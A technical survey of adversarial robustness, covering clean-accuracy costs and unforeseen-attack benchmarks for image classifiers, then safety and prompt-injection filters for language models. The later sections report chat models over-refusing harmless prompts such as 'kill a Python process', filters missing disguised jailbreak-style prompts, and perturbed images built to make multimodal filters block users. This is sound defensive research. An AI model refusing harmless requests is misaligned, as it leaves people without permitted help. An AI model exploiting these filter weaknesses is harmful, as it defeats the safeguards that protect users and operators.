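DPLS gives the largest gain in robust accuracy with almost no overall downside. It raised robust accuracy more on the five difficult classes (from 35.98% to 39.44%) than on the five easy ones (from 67.62% to 68.66%). With a million generated images added to the training set, the gain from DPLS was only about half a point, from 57.26% to 57.81%.

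On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, DPLS raised robust accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under A³. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this gap looks like gradient masking, where a network becomes harder to attack with gradients without a matching gain in robustness.

Softer labels probably lower the network's confidence on benign pictures that resemble the hard ones, so a detector that flags low PCS would reject more of them. Clean accuracy doesn't measure this effect. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the network learns to give the hardest pictures a PCS of about 0.44. On SVHN, Lee and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, which makes the label of the hardest picture uniform, with no information about its class. They report clean accuracy only as an average, so they don't show whether it fell on atypical pictures under any of these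 remedies.

### The price in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared all 186 networks on the RobustBench lists with ordinary networks. For 90 of them, a published accuracy exists for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture. The last column of the table gives the average difference for those 90.

| Data set and budget | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Clean accuracy compared with the same architecture |
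|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.92 points |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −13.96 points |

The accuracies of the ordinary networks come from different papers and training recipes, and the CIFAR-100 figure is based on only ten networks. About a quarter of the robust networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255 used extra training data, which probably makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. The average gap on CIFAR-100 is 29.47 points when the robust networks are compared with the best ordinary network of any architecture.

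Newer robust networks lose less clean accuracy. Robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, while those published in 2024 averaged 77.35%. The most robust network has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is still 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary network.

At the same budget, the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is nearly twice that on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 has about four times the share of atypical pictures. This is consistent with the loss falling mainly on atypical pictures. But CIFAR-100 also has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many pictures in each, so the comparison can't separate these possible causes.

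Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs in visual place recognition, where a system works out where a photograph was taken by finding a matching one in a database. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) compares plain adversarial training with a modified method, ARAFT, on two existing systems, scoring each by the share of photographs for which the top match is right. After three passes, scores on unaltered photographs had fallen by 9.5 and 6.9 points with plain adversarial training, and by 2.2 and 1.4 with ARAFT. When this loss was limited to 5 points, ARAFT reached robust scores of 47.3 and 55.3, while plain adversarial training produced no system within the limit. Plain training eventually reached higher robust scores, 56.1 and 58.3, but it overtook ARAFT only after losing 14.3 points on unaltered photographs for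 one system and 13.0 for the other.

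## Adversarially trained models under new attacks and new image sources

Papers nearly always report an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy against the kind of attack used in training, on test images from the same dataset as the training images. The ImageNet-UA benchmark changes the attack, and OODRobustBench changes either the attack or the images. Robustness drops sharply on both, though on ImageNet-UA adversarially trained networks still do far better than an undefended network of the same design.

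### Why protection against one attack may not carry over

Adversarial training optimises a network to resist only a chosen set of input changes, and that choice can determine which features the network relies on.

Suppose two classifiers each label a picture "panda" whenever their score is positive. Every panda picture has 100 weak features with a value of 0.2 each and one strong feature with a value of 0.6. Classifier A multiplies each weak feature by 0.1 and adds up the results, which gives a score of 2. Classifier B uses only the strong feature, so its score is 0.6.

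| Attack on the features | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| $L_\infty$ budget of 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $L_2$ budget of 1 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The $L_\infty$ attacker can lower every feature by 0.2, which wipes out all the weak ones at once. The $L_2$ attacker has to divide a fixed total, and can lower either each weak feature by 0.1 or the strong feature by 1. Training against the first attacker therefore favours B, training against the second favours A, and each classifier fails against the other attacker. In general, if a classifier's score is a sum of features with weights $w$, an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can lower it by

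$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| \;\;\text{under } L_\infty, \qquad \epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\;\;\text{under } L_2$$

Real networks are not simple sums, so the example shows only how such a failure can happen.

Some harmless changes exceed a small budget of either kind. For example, shifting an image of black and white stripes one pixel to the left can turn a black pixel white, which is the largest possible $L_\infty$ change, but a person would not notice the difference.

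### ImageNet-UA

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks against eight kinds of attack on a 100-class part of ImageNet. Their benchmark scores a network on six attacks that should not have been used in its training. One limits the total size of the pixel changes ($L_1$). Elastic warps the picture, JPEG changes the strengths of the wave patterns in a compressed file, and Fog, Snow and Gabor cover parts of the picture with simulated weather or striped noise. The attacker adjusts the effect to fool the network, for example by choosing the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. Adjusted snow lowered accuracy more than heavier random snow did.

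Accuracies under different attacks aren't directly comparable, because a given amount of fog may be much harder to resist than a given amount of warping. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each network with networks that trained against the attack in question. Adversarial training accuracy (ATA) is the best accuracy that such specialised networks reached under attack $A$ at strength $\epsilon_k$. The score for one attack, called UAR, is

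$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the tested network's accuracy. If its accuracies at the six strengths add up to 150 and those of the specialised networks add up to 300, it scores 50. A UAR of 50 therefore means half the accuracy of a specialist, not 50% accuracy. The six strengths run from barely harmful to plainly visible. This range matters, because a network trained against $L_2$ changes appeared to resist mild warping but failed when the warping was stronger.

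The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50 networks. The last column is the mean score over the six unforeseen attacks. The budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on $L_\infty$ | Score on $L_2$ | Mean on unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
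| $L_\infty$, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| $L_\infty$, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| $L_2$, budget 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Increasing the $L_\infty$ training budget from 8 to 32 raised the score against the $L_\infty$ attack from 82.6 to 88.1, but lowered the mean score on unforeseen attacks from 42.2 to 31.8. Testing only with $L_\infty$ would therefore have favoured the network that did worse on unforeseen attacks. Clean accuracy also fell, by 9 points, but this doesn't explain the lower mean, since the network trained with an $L_2$ budget of 4,800 had even lower clean accuracy and a mean of 50.5.

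The decline begins only at budgets larger than most trainers use. The mean score on unforeseen attacks rose steadily up to 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, and even at 32/255 it was more than twice that of the undefended network. So adversarial training against one attack gives some protection against others, but raising the training budget beyond a certain point can reduce that protection.

Training against $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together took twice the computation of $L_2$ training and raised the best mean only from 50.7 to 50.9.

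### The larger version of 2023

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues released a rebuilt ImageNet-UA under the same title. It uses the full ImageNet and has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. The main score is a network's average accuracy under eight of the attacks at medium strength. Unlike the 2019 scores, it involves no comparison to specialised networks, so the two can't be compared. A check with human viewers was meant to ensure that the pictures remained recognisable at that strength.

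On ResNet-50, $L_2$ training again did better than $L_\infty$ training. The average was 1.6% for the ordinary network, 10.0% for the best $L_\infty$ network and 13.9% for the best $L_2$ network. The average rose with the $L_\infty$ budget, from 6.4% at 2/255 to 7.9% at 4/255 and 10.0% at 8/255. This is consistent with the earlier decline, which was clear only at 16/255 and 32/255. The new version reports no results for those two budgets.

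An attacker can choose the most effective of the eight attacks, so the table also gives each network's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

| Network | Clean accuracy | $L_\infty$ attack, 4/255 | Average of eight attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, $L_\infty$ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% (Kaleidoscope) |
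| ResNet-50, $L_2$ training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-base, $L_\infty$ training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ViT-base, $L_\infty$ training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |

Kaleidoscope lays coloured polygons over the picture. It reduced both adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks to under 1%, so the average advantage of $L_2$ training over $L_\infty$ training does not help against this attack. The last row shows ConvNeXt-V2-large, a large modern network without adversarial training. It failed against $L_\infty$ changes but had a higher average than either adversarially trained ResNet-50, and it did better against Kaleidoscope (16.1%) than any adversarially trained network in the table.

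DINOv2, a network trained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures, had the best average, at about 27%, and its worst result was 14.2%, under Snow. Kaufmann and colleagues give two different figures for its accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack, 15.3% and 27.7%, but both are far below those of the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base and ViT-base networks. Evidently, a network can do fairly well on other attacks without being robust to $L_\infty$ changes.

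### 706 networks on new pictures and new attacks

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran about 60,700 evaluations on 706 networks, most of them adversarially trained. They took 187 of the networks from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest.

The benchmark covers 23 dataset shifts. Eight are natural shifts, which are collections of new pictures, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Two of the CIFAR-10 sets repeat the original collection process, one uses shrunken ImageNet photographs, and one contains drawings and other artistic renditions. The other fifteen shifts are corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and low contrast, each at five levels of severity. On the shifted pictures, each network faces the kind of attack it was trained against. Li and colleagues average the results for natural shifts and corruptions separately, then take the mean of the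 two.

The six unforeseen attacks alter pictures from the ordinary test set. Two use familiar distances, but with a larger budget or a different norm than in training. For a CIFAR-10 network trained at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, these are $L_\infty$ at 12/255 and $L_2$ at 0.5. The other four are ReColor, which changes colours; StAdv, which moves pixels slightly; and PPGD and LPA, which limit the change according to a learned measure of how different two pictures look to a person.

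The table gives the average fall in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | New picture source | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 27 | 22 |

Part of the fall under new attacks occurs because some of them have larger budgets. A network can never be more robust at 12/255 than at 8/255, since the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. Larger budgets also explain part of the 42-point fall. Those networks were trained with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, then tested with an $L_2$ budget of 1 and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, which allows much larger $L_2$ changes than they were trained on.

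Networks that were more robust on ordinary tests lost more points. The three CIFAR-10 networks below are from the top, middle and bottom of the published table.

| Network | Clean: ordinary | Clean: new source | Robust: ordinary | Robust: new source | Robust: new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, trained with generated pictures | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| WideResNet-34-20, stopped early | 85.3% | 66.4% | 53.5% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
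| PreActResNet-18, fast training | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% |

Averaged over new sources and new attacks, the top network lost about 31 percentage points of robust accuracy and the bottom one 18. Li and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns, because progress on the ordinary test carries over only partly to other tests. But the two networks lost about the same share of their robust accuracy, with the top one keeping 57% and the bottom one 58%. The top network is still the most robust of the three in every column.

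Adversarially trained networks have lower robust accuracy on images from a new source for two reasons. They classify fewer of these images correctly without an attack, and attacks overturn a larger share of their correct answers. The top network kept 76% of its correct answers under attack on ordinary images, but 58% on images from a new source. Both effects also appear with atypical images from the training distribution.

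Some losses were much larger than these averages. Networks lost 38 points on artistic renditions, 32 under low contrast and 30 in fog. They lost only 9 points on average under Gaussian noise, but one trained with a method called HAT lost 46 and fell from 22nd to 57th place. This matters for the 2020 test of uncommon inputs because every picture generated for it contained random noise. A similar test of adversarial training could give very different results for two networks with about the same robust accuracy on ordinary pictures.

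### A straight line from ordinary to shifted robustness

Li and colleagues plotted each network's robust accuracy on the ordinary test set against its robust accuracy on each shifted set. For most of the dataset shifts, the points lie close to a straight line:

$$R_{\text{shifted}} \approx a\,R_{\text{ordinary}} + b$$

The fit usually explains more than 90% of the variation between networks. Clean accuracy was already known to follow such lines in ordinary networks, but this result was still uncertain because clean and robust accuracy often move in opposite directions.

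The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the benchmark, the WideResNet-70-16 in the table above, has an ordinary robust accuracy of 70.76%. From this, the fitted lines predict about 39% on the natural shifts and about 52% on the corruptions, with a mean near 45%. The measured figure was 44.49%, so a developer could have estimated the drop to within about a point without attacking any shifted images.

The formula predicts the highest robustness on shifted images when a network is perfectly robust on ordinary ones ($R_{\text{ordinary}} = 100$). For dataset shifts, this ceiling is 66% on CIFAR-10 with $L_\infty$ training, 71% on CIFAR-10 with $L_2$ training, and 43% on ImageNet. For fog on ImageNet, the slope is about 0.1, so a gain of 10 points on ordinary images brings a gain of about 1 point on foggy ones.

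These ceilings are extrapolations. No CIFAR-10 network with $L_\infty$ training in the benchmark exceeds 71% on ordinary pictures, so there are no data for the line between 71% and 100%. The line also describes existing networks, mostly built with similar methods, and networks built with a new method might not follow it. Li and colleagues note that the networks furthest from the line under the less predictable shifts, such as noise, fog and artistic renditions, tend to be the better ones.

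The best robust networks have improved since then, to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet in Bunzel's comparison. If the CIFAR-10 line still holds, the best CIFAR-10 network should reach about 48% on shifted pictures, so a gain of 4.5 points on the ordinary test would mean a gain of about 3 points on new sources. On ImageNet, the most robust network in OODRobustBench scored 59.82% on ordinary pictures and 23.59% on shifted ones. Drawing a line from that network's scores to the 43% ceiling gives roughly 25% on shifted pictures for the newer network. The 48% and 25% figures are rough estimates.

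The relation is much weaker for new attacks than for new pictures. Robustness to one $L_p$ attack still predicts robustness to another fairly well. For attacks not based on $L_p$ distances, however, the slope is only 0.37, so 10 extra points of robustness to the familiar attack come with fewer than 4 against the unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10, robustness to StAdv and LPA was almost unrelated to $L_\infty$ robustness, although robustness to ReColor followed it closely.

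Kaufmann and colleagues, however, found that $L_p$ robustness correlates with robustness to unforeseen attacks. The two findings may be compatible. Kaufmann and colleagues included undefended networks in their collection, and the small ones do badly on nearly everything. A correlation is easier to see across such a wide range of networks. Among networks that are already fairly robust, performance against the familiar attack is a poor guide to which will best resist an unfamiliar one.

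### Deepfake detectors trained against one attack

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested whether training against one attack protects against others on a different task, classifying pictures of faces as real or synthetic. They retrained five classifiers from scratch on 80% clean and 20% adversarial pictures, using one of three attacks. These were FGSM, PGD and FPBA, which also alters the picture's frequency patterns and targets this kind of classifier. The budget was 9/255. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that the classifiers got wrong, averaged over the five.

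| Training | Tested on PGD | Tested on FGSM | Tested on FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Trained on PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| Trained on FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
| Trained on FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |

Adversarial training nearly eliminated errors on the attack it used. On the other two attacks, it cut errors by roughly half but still left error rates between 30% and 52%. FGSM and PGD limit the same distance with the same budget, so they allow the same changes to a picture. Even so, models trained on FGSM misclassified half of PGD's pictures, probably because FGSM's single step produces only a narrow sample of the changes the budget allows.

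Training on two attacks did not always protect against a third better than training on one. Classifiers trained on both FGSM and FPBA had an error rate of 29.7% on PGD, clearly lower than those trained on either alone. But classifiers trained on both PGD and FGSM had an error rate of 35.7% on FPBA, higher than the 29.5% for those trained on PGD alone.

These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. Serrano and colleagues made the test images by attacking the original classifiers, not the retrained ones, so the attacks were oblivious to the defence even in what they call the white-box setting. The near-zero errors show that a retrained classifier recognises a familiar kind of perturbation, but an attacker who targeted it directly would very likely do better.

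Adversarial training lost most of its benefit when the pictures came from a different source. On a second collection, made with a different face-swapping method, the undefended classifiers got 53.0% of the attacked pictures wrong, and those trained on all three attacks got 59.1% wrong. Some of these errors would have occurred without an attack, because the classifiers were also much worse at classifying clean faces in that collection, with an AUC of about 80%, compared with 95% on the original collection. Adversarial training raised the clean AUC on the second collection slightly, to 82.1% with all three attacks, so the extra errors that the adversarially trained classifiers made under attack don't come from a general loss of accuracy.

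### Training methods that did better

Some training methods improve robustness to attacks the network has not seen. Li and colleagues measure this improvement as the network's actual robustness minus the value predicted from its ordinary robustness. Three methods stood out under new attacks.

- Hypersphere embedding, which constrains the network's internal representations, lay 16.2 points above the line.
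- MMA, which trains each picture to lie as far from the decision boundary as possible, lay 10.7 points above.
- Adaptive smoothing, which combines a robust network with an accurate one, lay 9.4 points above.

The network with hypersphere embedding had only 53.8% robust accuracy on the familiar attack but averaged 46.2% on the six unforeseen ones, which moved it from 70th place to 3rd. The network with adaptive smoothing reached 69.5% on the familiar attack and 46.7% on the unforeseen ones. The network that led the ordinary ranking reached 35.8% on the unforeseen attacks. Li and colleagues ran the six attacks with the same settings against every network, so attacks adapted to hypersphere embedding or adaptive smoothing might shrink the lead of these two networks.

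Other methods gain robustness to new attacks but do noticeably worse in other respects. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) allows the attacker any change within a learned measure of visual difference. Variation regularisation (VR) adds a penalty when the network's internal representations vary too much. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 networks. Its last column is the average over the four attacks not defined by $L_p$ distances.

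| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | Attacks outside $L_p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 49.4% | 19.1% |
| VR, ResNet-18 | 72.9% | 48.9% | 24.8% |
| PAT, ResNet-50 | 71.6% | 28.6% | 48.4% |
| PAT with VR, ResNet-50 | 72.5% | 29.4% | 55.0% |

PAT with VR was nearly three times as accurate as PGD on the unusual attacks, but lost 11 points of clean accuracy and 20 points against ordinary $L_\infty$ changes. Two of the four unusual attacks were not new to it, because they limit the same kind of visual difference that PAT trains on. VR's loss of clean accuracy fits a pattern reported in *Position* (2024), a paper on open problems in adversarial robustness, where stronger regularisation improves robustness to unforeseen attacks but lowers clean accuracy.

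Changing the training images can avoid that trade-off. Kaufmann and colleagues combined $L_\infty$ training on CIFAR-10 with PixMix, which alters and mixes training images. At a budget of 4/255, adding PixMix raised average accuracy under their unforeseen attacks from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix without adversarial training reached only 15.0% on the attacks. A very large set of generated training images raised the average to about 51% and removed the difference between $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ training.

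They report an even larger gain, from 21.4% to 51.1%, for a method that trains against several $L_p$ attacks at once. The starting figure is doubtful, because elsewhere in the same study CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ training average between 37% and 46%. Against those averages, the gain is 5 to 14 points.

Gains on new picture sources are harder to find. More training data, larger networks and newer designs all raised robustness on these sources, but only a little beyond what the accompanying rise in ordinary robustness would predict. Methods built for corrupted pictures don't solve the problem either. CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's ranking for common corruptions, labelled 83.5% of the shifted CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, more than any adversarially trained network in the comparison, but only 0.5% of them under attack.

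## Filters for language models: unusual harmless and harmful prompts

Companies that run chatbots often put a separate safety filter in front of the language model. The filter is usually a smaller model that scores how harmful each incoming text looks and blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. It is a detector, like those for images, so it can miss a harmful text or raise a false alarm on a harmless one.

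Some filters look for harmful requests in general. Others look for prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a language model ignore its operator's instructions, often from inside a document the model is processing. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, point out that a filter's false alarm is final. The blocked text never reaches the language model, whereas a user can sometimes rephrase a request that a chatbot has wrongly refused.

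Prompts fall into four groups: plain harmless ones, plain harmful ones, harmless ones that resemble an attack, and harmful ones in disguise. A programmer's question about how to "kill a Python process", meaning to stop a running program, belongs in the third group. The last two groups correspond to the inputs in the 2020 image study whose confidence scores were typical of the opposite class. But researchers define the prompt groups by wording instead of a network's confidence, so a prompt stays in the same group whichever filter they test.

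### How researchers built the unusual groups

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as questions about weapons in video games. It also contains 200 harmful counterparts made with as few changes as possible, for example by replacing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". The paper tests chat models without a separate filter. The table counts full and partial refusals together.

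| Chat model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original safety instructions | 59.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2, no added instructions | 29.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, safety instructions | 18.8% | 96.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no added instructions | 1.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 99.5% |

Röttger and colleagues think the models relied too much on certain words. With its original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that put a violent word in an explicitly safe setting, such as a game.

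In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) covered all four groups in one data set for training and testing filters. They had language models write plain prompts, both harmful and harmless, and then rewrote prompts of both kinds in the style of real attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules. Three people labelled each test item. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was only moderate (0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the true label is less certain here than for a photograph of a familiar object.

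They scored filters by F1, which combines both kinds of error. If a filter catches $c$ harmful prompts, misses $m$ and raises $f$ false alarms,

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + m + f}$$

Llama Guard 2, a filter from Meta, scored 85.6% on plain prompts and 46.1% on rewritten ones. GPT-4, used as a filter, scored 93.4% and 81.6%. WildGuard, the filter that Rao and colleagues trained on their own data, scored 91.7% and 85.5%.

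F1 doesn't show which kind of error increased, but another of their experiments does. They placed each filter around a chat model that answered most disguised harmful prompts, then sent the filtered model 2,000 such prompts and 250 harmless ones in the same style.

| Filter | Disguised harmful prompts answered | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |
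| Aegis Guard, permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |

In the first five rows, every reduction in misses comes with more false alarms. WildGuard is an exception, probably in part because the test prompts come from the same research project as the method used to rewrite some of its training prompts. When Rao and colleagues left the rewritten prompts out of its training, its F1 on prompts of that kind fell from 85.5% to 77.1%.

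Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that resemble prompt injections, to test prompt injection filters. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in injection attacks than in ordinary requests, such as "ignore", and had a language model write sentences containing one, two or three of them. The table restates their accuracy figures as error rates.

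| Filter | False alarms, other harmless text | False alarms, NotInject | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 2.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 51.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 46.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 71.7% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 22.6% |

PromptGuard flagged nearly everything, so its result has little to do with trigger words. ProtectAI shows the effect of trigger words more clearly, as it raised three times as many false alarms on the trigger sentences as on other harmless text. Llama Guard 3 raised almost none, but it is a general safety filter and missed most of the injections. Newer general filters also do well on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite filter flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard flagged none of the first group and 3.5%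 of the second.

To reduce false alarms in their own filter, InjecGuard, Li and Liu ran each entry in its vocabulary through it separately. A single word can't be an attack, so any entry the filter flagged revealed a bias. They added 1,000 harmless sentences containing flagged words to the training data and retrained the filter. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and missed attacks also fell slightly, from 24.1% to 22.6%. However, the same language model wrote both the new training sentences and the NotInject sentences, using the same instructions, so the test may overstate the improvement.

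### Seven filters on all four groups

Shire and Kim trained three prompt injection filters on about 27,000 prompts and compared them with four ready-made filters. To test harmless prompts that resemble attacks, they selected 872 prompts about security, system instructions and similar topics from public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote another 600 themselves. A second person relabelled a sample of 200 prompts and agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.

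The table rounds to whole percentages. Some figures for ordinary prompts follow from the published F1 scores and the other error rate.

| Filter | False alarms: ordinary | False alarms: lookalikes | Misses: all test attacks | Misses: disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics (trained) | 5% | 41% | 2% | 3% |
| DistilBERT (trained) | 2% | 47% | 1% | 1% |
| DeBERTa (trained) | 1% | 38% | 1% | 1% |
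| ProtectAI | 5% | 22% | 14% | 9% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 45% | 80% | 6% | 3% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0% | 15% | 63% | 68% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 6% | 18% | 58% | 52% |

The three trained filters do far worse on the harmless lookalikes than on any other group. Their error rates on the disguised attacks are only 1% to 3%, but the training data contains the same kinds of disguise, so these rates are weak evidence of how the filters would handle new kinds. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3, which have broader aims than catching prompt injection, mostly fail by missing attacks.

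The trained filters seem to have learned that certain vocabulary signals an attack. Shire and Kim also tried a fixed list of suspicious phrases. It caught only 3.5% of the attacks and never flagged an ordinary harmless prompt, but flagged 22.9% of the harmless lookalikes. Changing the format around the lookalikes, for example by adding surrounding text, raised the three trained filters' false alarm rates to about 80%.

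DeBERTa's false alarms also tended to have very high attack scores. In one training run, it gave 32% of the lookalikes a score of at least 0.9 and 63% a score of at most 0.1, with few in between. Raising the threshold therefore unblocks few of the blocked prompts. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on each trained filter, and none gave an F1 of at least 95% together with a false alarm rate of 10% or less on the lookalikes from public collections. The lowest false alarm rates that kept F1 at 95% or above averaged between 23% and 28%.

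Retraining on additional harmless lookalikes nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts that Shire and Kim had written, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. Adding even more lookalikes didn't help. This is a reason to doubt that InjecGuard's gain on NotInject would carry over fully to real conversations. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a more systematic version of this approach, pairing every category of harmful prompt with harmless prompts on the same topic and in similar vocabulary, but its training examples are also synthetic.

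*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures the gap between the shares of harmful and harmless prompts that a filter blocks. With ordinary harmless prompts, the gap was 87 points for one text filter and 80 for another. With harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it was 22 points for the first and 71 for the second. The harmful prompts were the same in both comparisons, so false alarms must have risen by 65 points for the first filter but only 9 for the second.

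### Sources held out of training

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how well filters work on prompts from a new source. Fomin trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using 105,000 prompts from 18 data sets. The AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same data sets as the training prompts, as is usual, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each data set in turn and tested on that one. The chance that the classifiers rate a random harmless prompt as more suspicious than a random harmful one thus rose from about 1 in 250 to about 1 in 11.

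The likely cause is that a classifier can learn to recognise the data set instead of the attack. Six of the data sets contain only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these data sets also reveals the label. A separate classifier trained to identify which data set a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time.

Fomin also measured how much each feature of the classifier depends on particular data sets. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when data set $i$ is left out, the feature's retention is

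$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight drops from 0.8 to 0.1 when one data set is left out has a retention of 0.125, so most of its influence came from that data set. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were such shortcuts, depending on the language model. Reweighting the training prompts and balancing the classes did not close the gap in AUC. The AUC doesn't show whether the extra errors on new sources are misses or false alarms.

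Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard, the best filter overall, was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts and 33.8% accurate on the new ones. All but ten of the new prompts are harmful, so overall accuracy falls on them for any filter that does better on harmless prompts. Young also reports each filter's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately. Combining these figures with the overall accuracies narrows the miss rates to the ranges below.

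| Filter | False alarms | Misses: public prompts | Misses: new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 9% | 9–10% | 64–71% |
| WildGuard 7B | 8% | 15–16% | 56–63% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 12% | 17–18% | 50–57% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3% | 78–79% | 73–81% |

The three filters that did best on public prompts missed at least half of the new harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 did about equally badly on public and new harmful prompts, although its pooled accuracy fell by 26 points. Young suggests that the better filters may have seen the public prompts in training, but can't prove it. The new set is also small and written by one research team. Its harmless prompts are mostly ordinary conversation, so the false alarm rates are weak evidence of how the filters handle harmless prompts that look harmful.

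### Harmless images that filters reject

Filters that check pictures as well as text can be attacked more directly. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless photographs so that four such filters would classify them as unsafe. An attacker could post these pictures online, and the filter would then block people who used them in ordinary requests. The attacker needs the filter's weights but doesn't know what text a user will send with the picture. The table gives the attack's success rate on realistic requests, with photographs from two collections and $L_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 and 16/255.

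| Filter | TextVQA, 8/255 | TextVQA, 16/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 | VQAv2, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 77.5% | 79.2% | 74.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Guard | 80.6% | 85.9% | 78.4% | 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 77.2% |

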